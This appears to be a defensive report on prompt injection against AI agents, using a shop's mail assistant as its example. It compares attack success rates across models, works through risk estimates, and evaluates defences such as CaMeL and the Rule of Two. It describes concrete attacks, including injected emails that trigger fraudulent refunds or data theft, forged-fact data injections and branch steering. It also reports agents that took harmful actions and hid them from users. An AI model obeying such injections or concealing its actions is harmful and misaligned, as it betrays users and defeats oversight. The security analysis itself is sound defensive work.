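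| Llama-3.1-70B | 26.1% | Seven | 75% for access bypass, 54% for credential theft and 42% for financial fraud |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-32B | 2.1% each | Almost only one | At most 19%, for access bypass in Slack |

The Qwen models refused nearly everything else and often described the injected text as a phishing attempt. Llama-3.1-70B, by contrast, carried out more than half of the attempts at credential theft, an obviously malicious goal. Companies therefore can't assume that every model will refuse to steal passwords.

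Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that the threat is broad for the strongest models and narrow for weaker ones. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because Qwen2.5-72B was far harder to attack than Llama-3.1-70B despite being slightly larger. Differences in training seem a more likely explanation, but the study didn't isolate them.

With about 100 cases per family, each rate could be off by roughly ten percentage points, so the order of Grok's middle results means little. Each family also has its own tool call, and some calls may be easier to make. A high rate for access bypass could mean that models treat it as mostly harmless, or just that the call needs fewer details. Several of the models, including both Llama and both Qwen models, are also well behind current ones.

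### What attackers achieved in public competitions

Competitions let many people try their own attacks, which tests a model harder than a fixed list of payloads does. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of their deployment. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Participants repeatedly got every model to carry out every target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded more often than direct ones.

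The AI security company Gray Swan ran a later competition with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those. The 16% figure is more relevant for an application whose answers nobody reads closely.

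The organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an injection gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another kind of scenario, an agent that should fix a bug adds a backdoor to the program instead. Marking email as read and editing code are routine for these agents. The competition didn't vary how close the harmful actions were to the task, which Dziemian and colleagues left to future work, so it doesn't show how much the closeness helped the attackers.

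A model's resistance can vary widely between scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, but never in the other 24. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37. The scenarios differed in their tools and settings as well as their goals, so Claude's resistance in those 24 can't be attributed to the goals alone.

Unlike someone writing to the shop, the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. But the agent responded only once, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

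### Figures in the system cards

Developers now often report injection tests in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Many of these tests replay attacks from Gray Swan's competitions and measure the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 and its competitors, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar comparison. Gray Swan also publishes a tracker, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives results from around the start of December 2026.

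| Model | Source of the figure | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

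GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, presumably because the two companies used different selections of attacks, so the table is a poor basis for ranking GPT-6 Astra against Claude Opus 5. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be explained by the selection of attacks. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives another high figure from the tracker, 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A business that switches models to save money could multiply its risk even if the new model has no extra permissions.

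The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of attacks. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An older result shows how wrong this can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. We would expect this shortfall if some scenarios were easy to attack and others very hard, although attackers repeating the same ideas could also produce it. If the scenarios do differ that much, the average success rate is a poor estimate of the rate for any one of them.

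Attack success rates also depend on the setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Claude Opus 5 later did much better in the browser, where attackers failed in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a weakness in 1–2% of cases.

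Replaying old attacks may also overstate a new model's resistance, because nobody has adapted them to that model. OpenAI therefore also ran its automated attacker against GPT-6 Astra, which resisted 99.79% of attempts. However, OpenAI had trained Astra against attackers of this type, so a different approach might succeed more often.

None of these figures gives a separate rate for each goal. OpenAI's benchmark covers data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments, but the 8.5% is an average across all of them. Two models could get the same score even if one often made unauthorised payments but never destroyed data, and the other did the reverse. The first would be much worse for the shop, whose assistant can issue refunds but can't delete the customer database.

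### What a refusal is worth

A recent, well-trained model will probably ignore a crude order to wipe every file that someone emails to thousands of businesses. The low compliance rates that Khodayari and colleagues found for payloads on web pages support this. This lowers the shop's risk from careless attackers and pranksters, who may well be the most numerous.

The model's training protects much less reliably against fraudulent refunds, because a fraudulent request can look exactly like an honest one. More training against harmful requests won't help the model identify who is entitled to the money, and if developers made it suspicious of every refund request, it would turn away honest customers too.

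OpenAI found a similar pattern in tests that didn't focus on injection. It put agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured the harm they caused. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, leaked data at 14.1% and took destructive actions at 2.9%. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 6.8%, 4.3% and zero. Both models had the lowest rate for destructive actions, which are the easiest harm to recognise. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks may have offered more chances to make a payment than to destroy something.

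An attacker can also pursue a harmful goal through an injected task that looks harmless. For example, someone who wants to find out where a customer lives can write as that customer, say that a parcel has gone missing, and ask which address the shop has on file. The goal may be as bad as any in a benchmark, but the model receives only a question about a delivery, which the shop wants it to answer.

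## How can the risk be estimated when the goal is unknown?

The shop's owner has to decide whether the mail assistant is safe enough to run and how much to spend on making it safer, even without knowing what an attacker wants. Both decisions depend on the likelihood and size of a loss, which in turn depend partly on the attacker's goal.

### Rating the attacker

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), written for US federal agencies, defines risk as a function of how much harm an event would cause and how likely the event is. For a deliberate attack, the assessor usually judges likelihood from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. The assessor estimates the chance that somebody will start the attack and the chance that it will then do harm, then combines the two.

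The guide rates an attacker's capability, targeting and intent on separate five-level scales. Capability runs from very limited skill and resources to the ability to keep up several coordinated attacks. Targeting runs from attackers who may have no particular victim in mind to those who persistently study one organisation. Intent runs from very low, for someone who only wants to disrupt or deface a system, to very high, for someone who wants to destroy a core part of the business.

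NIST lets organisations drop an attack from the list if they know of no adversary able to carry it out. The shop can rule out few attackers this way, because anyone who can write a persuasive email can try to hijack its mail assistant. Whether an attacker is targeting the shop specifically is harder to judge, because the same email could go to one shop or to 5,000.

The intent scale fits the shop poorly even if the owner knows the attacker's goal, because it combines what adversaries want with how carefully they hide. A thief who takes sensitive records and doesn't care about getting caught rates only low, one step above a vandal, although that indifference doesn't reduce the harm to customers.

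NIST points out that knowing an attacker's intent and targeting helps an organisation narrow the list of events to consider. Without that knowledge, the list stays long and the likelihoods are mostly guesses. NIST describes a range of ways to handle this, from assuming that the attack is certain to happen in the foreseeable future to assuming that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. The theft of the shop's records could therefore be rated either certain or unlikely under NIST's guidance. NIST also warns that an assessment is less rigorous when its figures include unstated subjective judgements, and suggests giving ranges where the uncertainty is large.

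### Scoring the flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) doesn't consider the attacker's intent, so it can be used when the goal is unknown. Software companies use it to score the severity of each flaw from 0 to 10. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security incident teams, maintains the system.

In CVSS version 3.1, the base score comes from eight metrics. Four describe how easily someone can exploit the flaw: how close the attacker must be, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user must take part. A fifth, scope, records whether the damage spreads to something under a different security authority. The other three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. Analysts assume a reasonable worst case across all the settings where the product is used, but count only outcomes they are confident an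 attacker could achieve.

Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* argues that this works for prompt injection when the attack triggers a tool. Its example, a customer service chatbot with a tool for looking up orders, is similar to the shop's assistant.

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) have both scored EchoLeak, the attack that got Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak an employee's data through an image address. Their scores appear in the record at GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws.

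| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack route | Over a network | Over a network |
| Difficulty | Low | Low |
| Privileges needed | None | None |
| User involvement | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3, critical | 7.5, high |

Both calculations give 3.9 for ease of exploitation. NVD adds 3.6 for impact, for a total of 7.5. Microsoft adds 4.7. Because Microsoft rated the scope as changed, the formula then multiplies its total by 1.08, which gives 9.3. If NVD had agreed with Microsoft only about scope, its score would have been 8.6. If it had agreed only about integrity, its score would have been 8.2.

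The record includes no explanation for either choice. Microsoft may have reasoned that Copilot exposed material from separate services, such as mail and file storage, and that the injected text altered Copilot's answer. NVD may have treated Copilot and those services as a single system. Both readings seem defensible, and the boundary will be just as hard to draw for any assistant built to connect other systems.

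Even their agreement about user involvement is debatable, because the attack could work only after the employee had asked Copilot a question. If NVD had counted that question as user involvement, its score would have dropped to 6.5, which is rated medium.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rates technical impact separately, as either partial or total. The change log in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA rated EchoLeak "partial" on 11 June 2025. The GCVE record lists the rating as "total" from 14 June.

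The scorers agreed that a stranger could easily steal sensitive information, but they disagreed about much of the rest. This example covers only one flaw, so it can't show how often scorers disagree in this way. But none of these disagreements came from uncertainty about the attacker's goal, so leaving intent out of a score doesn't make it objective.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that a base score isn't an estimate of risk. *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, advises against using CVSS alone to assess risk. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will observe attempts to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 its estimate for EchoLeak was 7.2%, higher than for about 94% of the flaws it covers. That is surprisingly high for a flaw Microsoft had fixed over a year earlier, and it shows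 that a general forecast can be a poor guide to the risk at any one company.

Another drawback for the shop is that FIRST excludes monetary loss from CVSS's scope. Cutting the refund limit from £200 to £20 would remove 90% of the possible fraud but might not change the score.

### Starting from the worst case

The shop can also start from the harm an attacker could cause through the assistant and ask which loss would be largest. NIST calls this an asset- or impact-oriented approach. Instead of starting with a list of adversaries, the shop lists the consequences that matter and then looks for events that could cause them. NIST notes that either starting point can lead an assessor to overlook some risks, so it helps to use both.

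This method doesn't require any assumption about the attacker's goal. If the assistant can look up 20,000 customers and write to any address, the theft of every record is on the list, even if nobody has ever tried it. For a single system, NIST treats the worst-case impact as an upper limit on the risk, but adds that the risk can exceed this limit if several losses happen together or the same one happens repeatedly. At the shop, one attacker could cause both by stealing the records and then issuing fraudulent refunds every day until somebody noticed.

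But the owner can't set a budget from the worst case alone, because the budget also depends on how often the loss is likely to happen. A £2 million loss that happens once in ten years justifies more spending than one that happens once in ten thousand years.

### The expected loss from one successful injection

To bring likelihood back in, the shop can estimate the average loss from an injection that works. Let *g* stand for a goal, *p<sub>g</sub>* for the probability that the attacker has that goal, given that the injection has succeeded, and *L<sub>g</sub>* for the resulting loss. The expected loss is

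$$E[L]=\sum_g p_g L_g$$

where the probabilities add up to 1.

In this example, the owner considers four goals. A nuisance attack costs £500 in staff time, biased replies cost £5,000 in lost orders, one day of refund fraud costs £100,000, and the theft of all the records costs £2,000,000, or £100 per customer. These losses and the two sets of probabilities in the table are invented. In the "mostly pranks" set, theft has a 0.1% probability, close to the share of exfiltration attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages. The "targeted" set might suit attackers who write to the shop because they know what it sells and how it handles refunds.

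| Goal | Loss | Mostly pranks: probability | Mostly pranks: contribution | Targeted: probability | Targeted: contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuisance | £500 | 90% | £450 | 40% | £200 |
| Biased replies | £5,000 | 9% | £450 | 20% | £1,000 |
| Refund fraud for a day | £100,000 | 0.9% | £900 | 20% | £20,000 |
| Theft of all records | £2,000,000 | 0.1% | £2,000 | 20% | £400,000 |
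| Expected loss | | | £3,800 | | £421,200 |

The expected loss is about 111 times as high with the targeted probabilities, although the assistant, its tools and the four losses are the same. An owner might accept the risk given the lower figure but would probably switch the assistant off given the higher one.

Even within the "mostly pranks" set, the expected loss depends heavily on the smallest probability, that of theft. Theft has a probability of only 0.1% but contributes more than half of the £3,800. If its probability were 1%, with the difference taken from nuisance attacks, the expected loss would be about £21,800.

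The shop has no realistic way to tell a 0.1% chance of theft from a 1% chance. If the true probability were 1% per successful injection, there would still be a 5% chance (0.99^300) of seeing no thefts in 300 successful injections. A small shop will never record that many, and the damage from them would put it out of business.

Counts of attempted attacks can't simply replace these probabilities either, because models carry out some goals more often than others. Suppose the "mostly pranks" percentages describe attempts, and the model carries out 20% of the fraudulent refund requests but only 2% of everything else. Refund fraud would then make up about 8% of successful injections, up from 0.9% of attempts, and the expected loss would rise to about £11,000.

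### The same sum with less access

Now suppose the shop restricts the assistant. It can look up only the record of the person who wrote in and reply only to the address on that record. It can issue five refunds a day by itself, and staff must approve any more.

A successful theft now exposes one record, at a cost of £100. An attacker who forges a customer's address gains little, because the reply goes to the customer. Refund fraud costs at most £1,000 a day (five refunds of £200). The restrictions don't affect nuisance attacks or biased replies.

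| Goal | Loss before | Loss after | Contribution, mostly pranks | Contribution, targeted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuisance | £500 | £500 | £450 | £200 |
| Biased replies | £5,000 | £5,000 | £450 | £1,000 |
| Refund fraud for a day | £100,000 | £1,000 | £9 | £200 |
| Theft | £2,000,000 | £100 | £0.10 | £20 |
| Expected loss | | | about £909 | £1,420 |

The worst case for a single goal falls from £2,000,000 to £5,000, and both expected losses fall too. The two estimates are also much closer together, with the targeted figure now about 1.6 times the other, down from 111 times. An owner who doesn't know which set of probabilities is right can now plan for a loss of around £1,000 to £1,500, whereas the estimates before the change gave almost no guidance.

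This isn't an accident of the chosen numbers. An average can't be lower than the smallest loss or higher than the largest, so narrowing the range of losses limits how much the probabilities can matter. For any two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*,

$$\big|E_p[L]-E_q[L]\big|\;\le\; d(p,q)\,\big(L_{\max}-L_{\min}\big),\qquad d(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_g|p_g-q_g|$$

Here *d* is the share of probability that would have to move between goals to turn one set into the other. In the example it is one half, because nuisance is 50 percentage points less likely in the targeted set and those points are spread over the other three goals. The two estimates could therefore have differed by up to about £1 million before the restrictions, but they differed by £417,400. After the restrictions they could differ by at most £2,450, and they differ by £511.

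The shop has much more control over the losses on the right-hand side of that formula than over the probabilities. It can reduce the largest loss by changing the assistant's access, without learning anything about the people who write in.

Attackers may respond to the restrictions. NIST calls this threat shifting, and its examples include waiting longer, choosing a less protected victim and changing the method. An attacker who can no longer steal the records might try to influence the assistant's replies. But even if every attacker did this, the expected loss would be £5,000. Before the restrictions, a similar shift toward theft could have raised it to £2 million.

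The £5,000 limit depends on somebody checking the refunds. At £1,000 a day, fraud that nobody notices for five days costs as much as the biased replies, and a month of it costs £30,000. The restrictions must also work. If the assistant's account could still reach the whole customer database by some other route, the £100 figure for theft would be wrong.

### What the sum leaves out

The four goals leave out deleted mail, inflated computing bills and instructions planted for later use, and no list can include a goal that nobody has thought of. A partial remedy is to reserve some probability for "anything else" and give it the largest reachable loss. If the owner reserves 5% and scales down the "mostly pranks" probabilities to fit, the expected loss before the restrictions rises from £3,800 to about £103,600. After the restrictions, it rises only from £909 to about £1,114. The £1,114 figure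 assumes that no unlisted goal could cost more than £5,000, which the owner can check only by going through the assistant's powers again.

The sum also covers only the shop's own losses. The £100 per stolen record might pay for warning the customer and dealing with complaints, but it wouldn't cover the savings a customer loses to a scammer who knows what they ordered. If 200 of the 20,000 customers each lost £1,000 this way, that would add £200,000, and the shop might never hear about most of it. NIST includes harm to individuals and other organisations in its definition of impact, so an assessment that follows the guide should count these losses.

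Some harm to outsiders can't sensibly be priced. If an attacker uses the assistant to find a former partner's new address, the theft involves one record and appears in the restricted example as a loss of £100. NIST allows an assessor to report different kinds of impact separately instead of combining them into one number. For the shop, an assessor could report a figure in pounds and note separately that the assistant can reveal where people live.

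An average can also obscure a loss the business couldn't survive. A 0.1% chance of losing £2 million adds £2,000 to the expected loss, the same as a certain loss of £2,000. The shop could pay £2,000 out of a week's takings, but losing £2 million would probably close it. The worst case is therefore worth examining even if the probabilities are reliable.

Finally, the formula estimates the loss from one successful injection. To get a yearly figure, the shop must multiply that loss by the number of successful injections it expects in a year, which it doesn't know either. That number scales every goal's contribution equally, so it doesn't change which losses matter most.

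### Does a worst-case analysis make everything critical?

Critics of worst-case analysis object that it gives everything the top rating. The way organisations score ordinary flaws gives this objection some support. If a vendor gives no details about a flaw, NVD scores it 10.0. README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* reports that the newer version of CVSS has a similar rule, under which a company that doesn't know whether a flaw affects a critical asset should assume the worst. If the shop applied the same rule to every application whose attackers have unknown goals, it would label its mail assistant, website chatbot and bookkeeping software critical, and would not know which to fix first.

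FIRST responds that the base score is only a starting point. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that organisations adjust the score with information about current threats and their own systems. But README quotes a warning that organisations without the staff to do this will just use the supplier's score. FIRST's representative replied that a company can assess its systems once and apply the result to every later score.

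The objection is much weaker when the worst case is based on reachable harm, because the owner knows what each application can do. A program that only summarises supplier offers might have a worst case of £5,000, compared with £2 million for the unrestricted mail assistant. The shop can use those figures to decide which application to deal with first. A large company with fifty agents that can all read every document would still have to give each one the top rating. Those ratings would be accurate, but the company would have to use likelihood to decide which agent to restrict first.

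Other critics argue that the worst case is unrealistic because most of the injections researchers find are harmless. Unit 42 described a gap between the severe attacks researchers had demonstrated and the milder ones they had found in real use, such as hidden requests in CVs and messages to deter scrapers. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, yet nobody has reported a victim. A shop that spends heavily on attacks seen only in demonstrations may neglect ordinary problems such as stolen passwords.

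This is a fair argument about how much to worry, but it doesn't justify leaving the assistant unrestricted. Even under the "mostly pranks" probabilities, where 90% of successful injections are a nuisance, the rare theft accounts for most of the expected loss. The observations also come mainly from public web pages, so they provide little evidence about people who email a shop.

Comparing the cost of the restrictions with what they save can settle part of the dispute. Suppose the shop spends £1,000 a year in staff time approving the extra refunds and handling requests the assistant can no longer deal with. With the "mostly pranks" probabilities, the restrictions save about £2,891 per successful injection, so they pay for themselves if one occurs roughly every three years. With the targeted probabilities, they save £419,780 per successful injection, so one every 420 years or so is enough. An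 owner convinced that most attackers are pranksters should therefore still restrict the assistant, unless successful injections are rarer than one every three years or the staff time costs much more than £1,000.

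## Which defences limit the damage whatever the attacker wants?

Caps, permissions and the application's design limit what a hijacked assistant can do, whatever the attacker wants. If a shop's assistant can issue only five refunds a day, that limit applies whether the email came from a thief, a prankster or a mistaken customer. Filters and model training only lower the chance of a hijack. A filter that scans incoming mail for injected instructions has to tell hostile mail from ordinary mail, and if it misses one hostile email, the sender can use every tool the assistant has.

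### Defences that have to recognise an attack

A typical filter is a second model that reads text going into or out of the main one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) accept in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that filters make attacks harder, because the attacker has to deceive two models. But they point out that no such filter is guaranteed to catch everything. Training has the same limit, because the model still has to notice that a sentence in an email is an instruction from the wrong person.

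The simplest filters block known phrases. David C advises caution with these because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even a detector that catches 99% of injections fails as security, since attackers will look for the other 1%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger attacks, tailored to each defence, got past published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking.

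Willison's standard is a little strict for a shop. Much of a shop's hostile mail may come from people who copy a payload and send it once, and a filter that stops 99 in 100 of those emails is worth having. The filter is much less effective against someone who reads the reply, rewords the email and tries again, and someone that persistent probably has a more serious aim than a prank.

Some attacks contain almost nothing that a filter could recognise. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies payloads that contain no instructions. The attacker's text imitates the format in which an application presents facts to the model. The model mistakes part of that text for something the application recorded, such as a sender's name or the result of an earlier check, and continues the user's task using false facts. The researchers count this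 as a kind of indirect prompt injection, although the model follows no injected instruction.

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections in tests but none of the 108 data injections, which plant a forged fact instead of an order. An agent running on GPT-5.2 with no extra defence obeyed only 0.2% of the ordinary injections, which came from an existing collection, but 49.1% of the data injections succeeded. Training had taught the model to distrust orders that appear in the wrong place, which didn't help it detect forged facts.

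### Six patterns that restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that some injections will succeed. They require that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this requirement with current models, so each of their six design patterns gives up some flexibility.

In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into an action from a fixed list, and it never sees the action's results. A customer service chatbot built this way might only be able to send a customer a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings.

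In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to its own isolated model, which may return only a tightly limited answer such as yes or no. A later step combines the answers. In the paper's example, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files.

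Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, without seeing them, and ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool runs. The code-then-execute pattern extends this design by having the privileged model write the whole job as a program.

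The context-minimisation pattern mainly addresses direct injection. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to offer a huge discount. The agent turns the message into a database query, and the system deletes the message from the context before the agent writes its answer.

The action-selector pattern suits the shop's mail assistant better than plan-then-execute. When staff tell the assistant to clear the inbox, it can plan little in advance because the right action depends on the contents of each email. Under the action-selector pattern, the shop could allow four actions: send the delivery status, send the returns policy, open a refund request, or pass the email to staff. The model picks one, and ordinary software then finds the customer's record and sends a standard reply to the address in that record. The model never sees the record or writes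 the reply, so a hijacker can only make it pick the wrong action.

The shop could no longer send personal replies, and staff would have to answer every question the list didn't cover. An attacker could also still trigger the most harmful action on the list. If the shop added "grant a refund", any email could trigger one, and the software itself would have to check the order, the card and the daily cap.

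For supplier offers, the shop could use map-reduce. A separate model reads each offer and fills in a product code, a price and a delivery date, and ordinary software sorts the results. A hidden instruction can't remove a competitor's cheaper offer, because the model that reads it never receives the competitor's email. The supplier can still quote a false price, as suppliers always could.

### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labelled data

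The dual LLM pattern has a weakness that Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out in 2025. If the privileged model asks for Bob's address and an injection makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, every step of the plan is correct and the document still goes to the attacker. Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), adds labels to the data. Willison goes through a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

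1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step. Nothing in the email can add a step.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
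4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value that derives from another inherits its label, so the address counts as untrusted, like the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. If the policy allows mail only to trusted recipients, the interpreter blocks a message to an unknown address or asks the user about it.

The shop could write a policy that allows a customer's record to be sent only to that customer. This would stop an attacker from stealing records by email, whatever the attacker's purpose.

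CaMeL has more trouble with the shop's main job. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that designs of this kind struggle when untrusted data determine which actions the task needs, as customers' emails do. The program can contain branches, for example one for delivery questions and one for refunds, but then the content of an email decides which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call the abuse of this "branch steering". They demonstrated it on agents that operate a computer screen, using a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement to lead the agent to an attacker's website. The agent was still following its plan, which included closing cookie notices. At the shop, a false complaint would lead to the refund branch, so the shop would still depend on its refund limits to contain the loss.

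### What CaMeL costs, and its successors

CaMeL also prevents some legitimate work. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo's tasks. Later tests of the released software by other teams were less flattering. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival system that the paper introduces. Choi and colleagues measured the cost alongside protection against data injection:

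| Defence | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random tags on field names, which an attacker can't guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strictest setting | 0% | 36.5% |

These studies used different models, policies and adaptations, so the completion rates aren't repeated measurements of the same thing, but in all of them the defences appear to reduce task completion substantially. At the shop, staff have to do each task the assistant can't complete, and at a completion rate of 36.5% the owner might reasonably doubt that the assistant is worth having.

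The protection also depends on correct implementation. In CaMeL's normal setting, 23.1% of the data injections succeeded. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which compares CaMeL with a more formal design, also reports weaknesses in CaMeL's defences.

Another gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to each of three agents: one that read a database, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated them. The researchers asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An injection in the database couldn't change the plan of the agent that read it. But the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the injection, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the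 whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Rates without CaMeL varied widely between models, with GPT-4.1 at 36.1% and GPT-5.5 at zero. Stronger models generally lost less of their ability to complete tasks, which suggests that this loss may shrink as models improve. The researchers ran these tests without policies on where data may go, so multi-CaMeL's 0.0% shows only that the benchmark's attacks failed. False data could still have done harm within a permitted plan.

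Another limitation of CaMeL is that it applies its policies as each tool call comes up, so a long job can fail at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole program before anything runs. If a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step and have the model repair it. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL, for agents that work through a computer screen, kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models.

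### Meta's Rule of Two

A business that can't rebuild its assistant around CaMeL may want a simpler test. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent have at most two of three properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

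An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its "changes state" condition also covers refunds and deletions.

Meta gives the example of a mail assistant and offers three ways for it to comply. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which would make it useless to a shop whose customers are strangers. It could work without private data, but then it could answer only general questions, such as when the shop opens. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The third option suits the shop best, although refunds would need a similar control.

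The mbgsec blog post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) welcomed the rule as a hard boundary, after a period when some AI companies still claimed they could fix prompt injection. Evoke Security (2025) called the rule a good starting point but not enough, and objected that human approval moves the burden to the user.

Meta's diagram also overstates how much the rule protects. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it labels every combination of two properties "Safe". But an assistant that reads mail from strangers and can write to any address could still send scams in the shop's name, even without access to customer records. The text of Meta's post, however, states that the rule doesn't cover spam, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

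The rule also doesn't depend on the amounts involved, so an agent that can refund £20 gets the same result as one that can refund £20,000. Like the trifecta, it can miss an attack that stored memory carries from one session to the next.

### False content in a permitted answer

Most of these restrictions control what an agent does and where its data go, so they may not prevent a false answer. Suppose the shop's staff ask an assistant running on CaMeL to summarise supplier offers. The plan is a program that reads the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and shows staff the result. An instruction in one email causes the quarantined model to leave out a competitor's lower price. The program runs exactly as written and no data leave the shop, but staff order from a more expensive supplier.

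Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the final answer, and propose using another model to check it for suspicious content. That check would be another filter, and it would need information about what the answer left out. Meta calls misinformation a lower-consequence outcome, which is fair compared with the theft of a whole inbox. But once the shop has restricted records and refunds, biased replies are the largest single loss on its list.

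| Approach | What it limits | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filters and training | Any harm, if they recognise the attack | Any harm, if they don't |
| Action-selector | Actions that aren't on the list | A wrong choice from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | Extra steps, such as deleting mail during a summary | False content and altered details in the planned steps |
| Map-reduce | One document's effect on how the agent treats others | A false answer about that document |
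| Dual LLM | Tool calls of the attacker's choosing | False text and wrong values, such as a swapped address |
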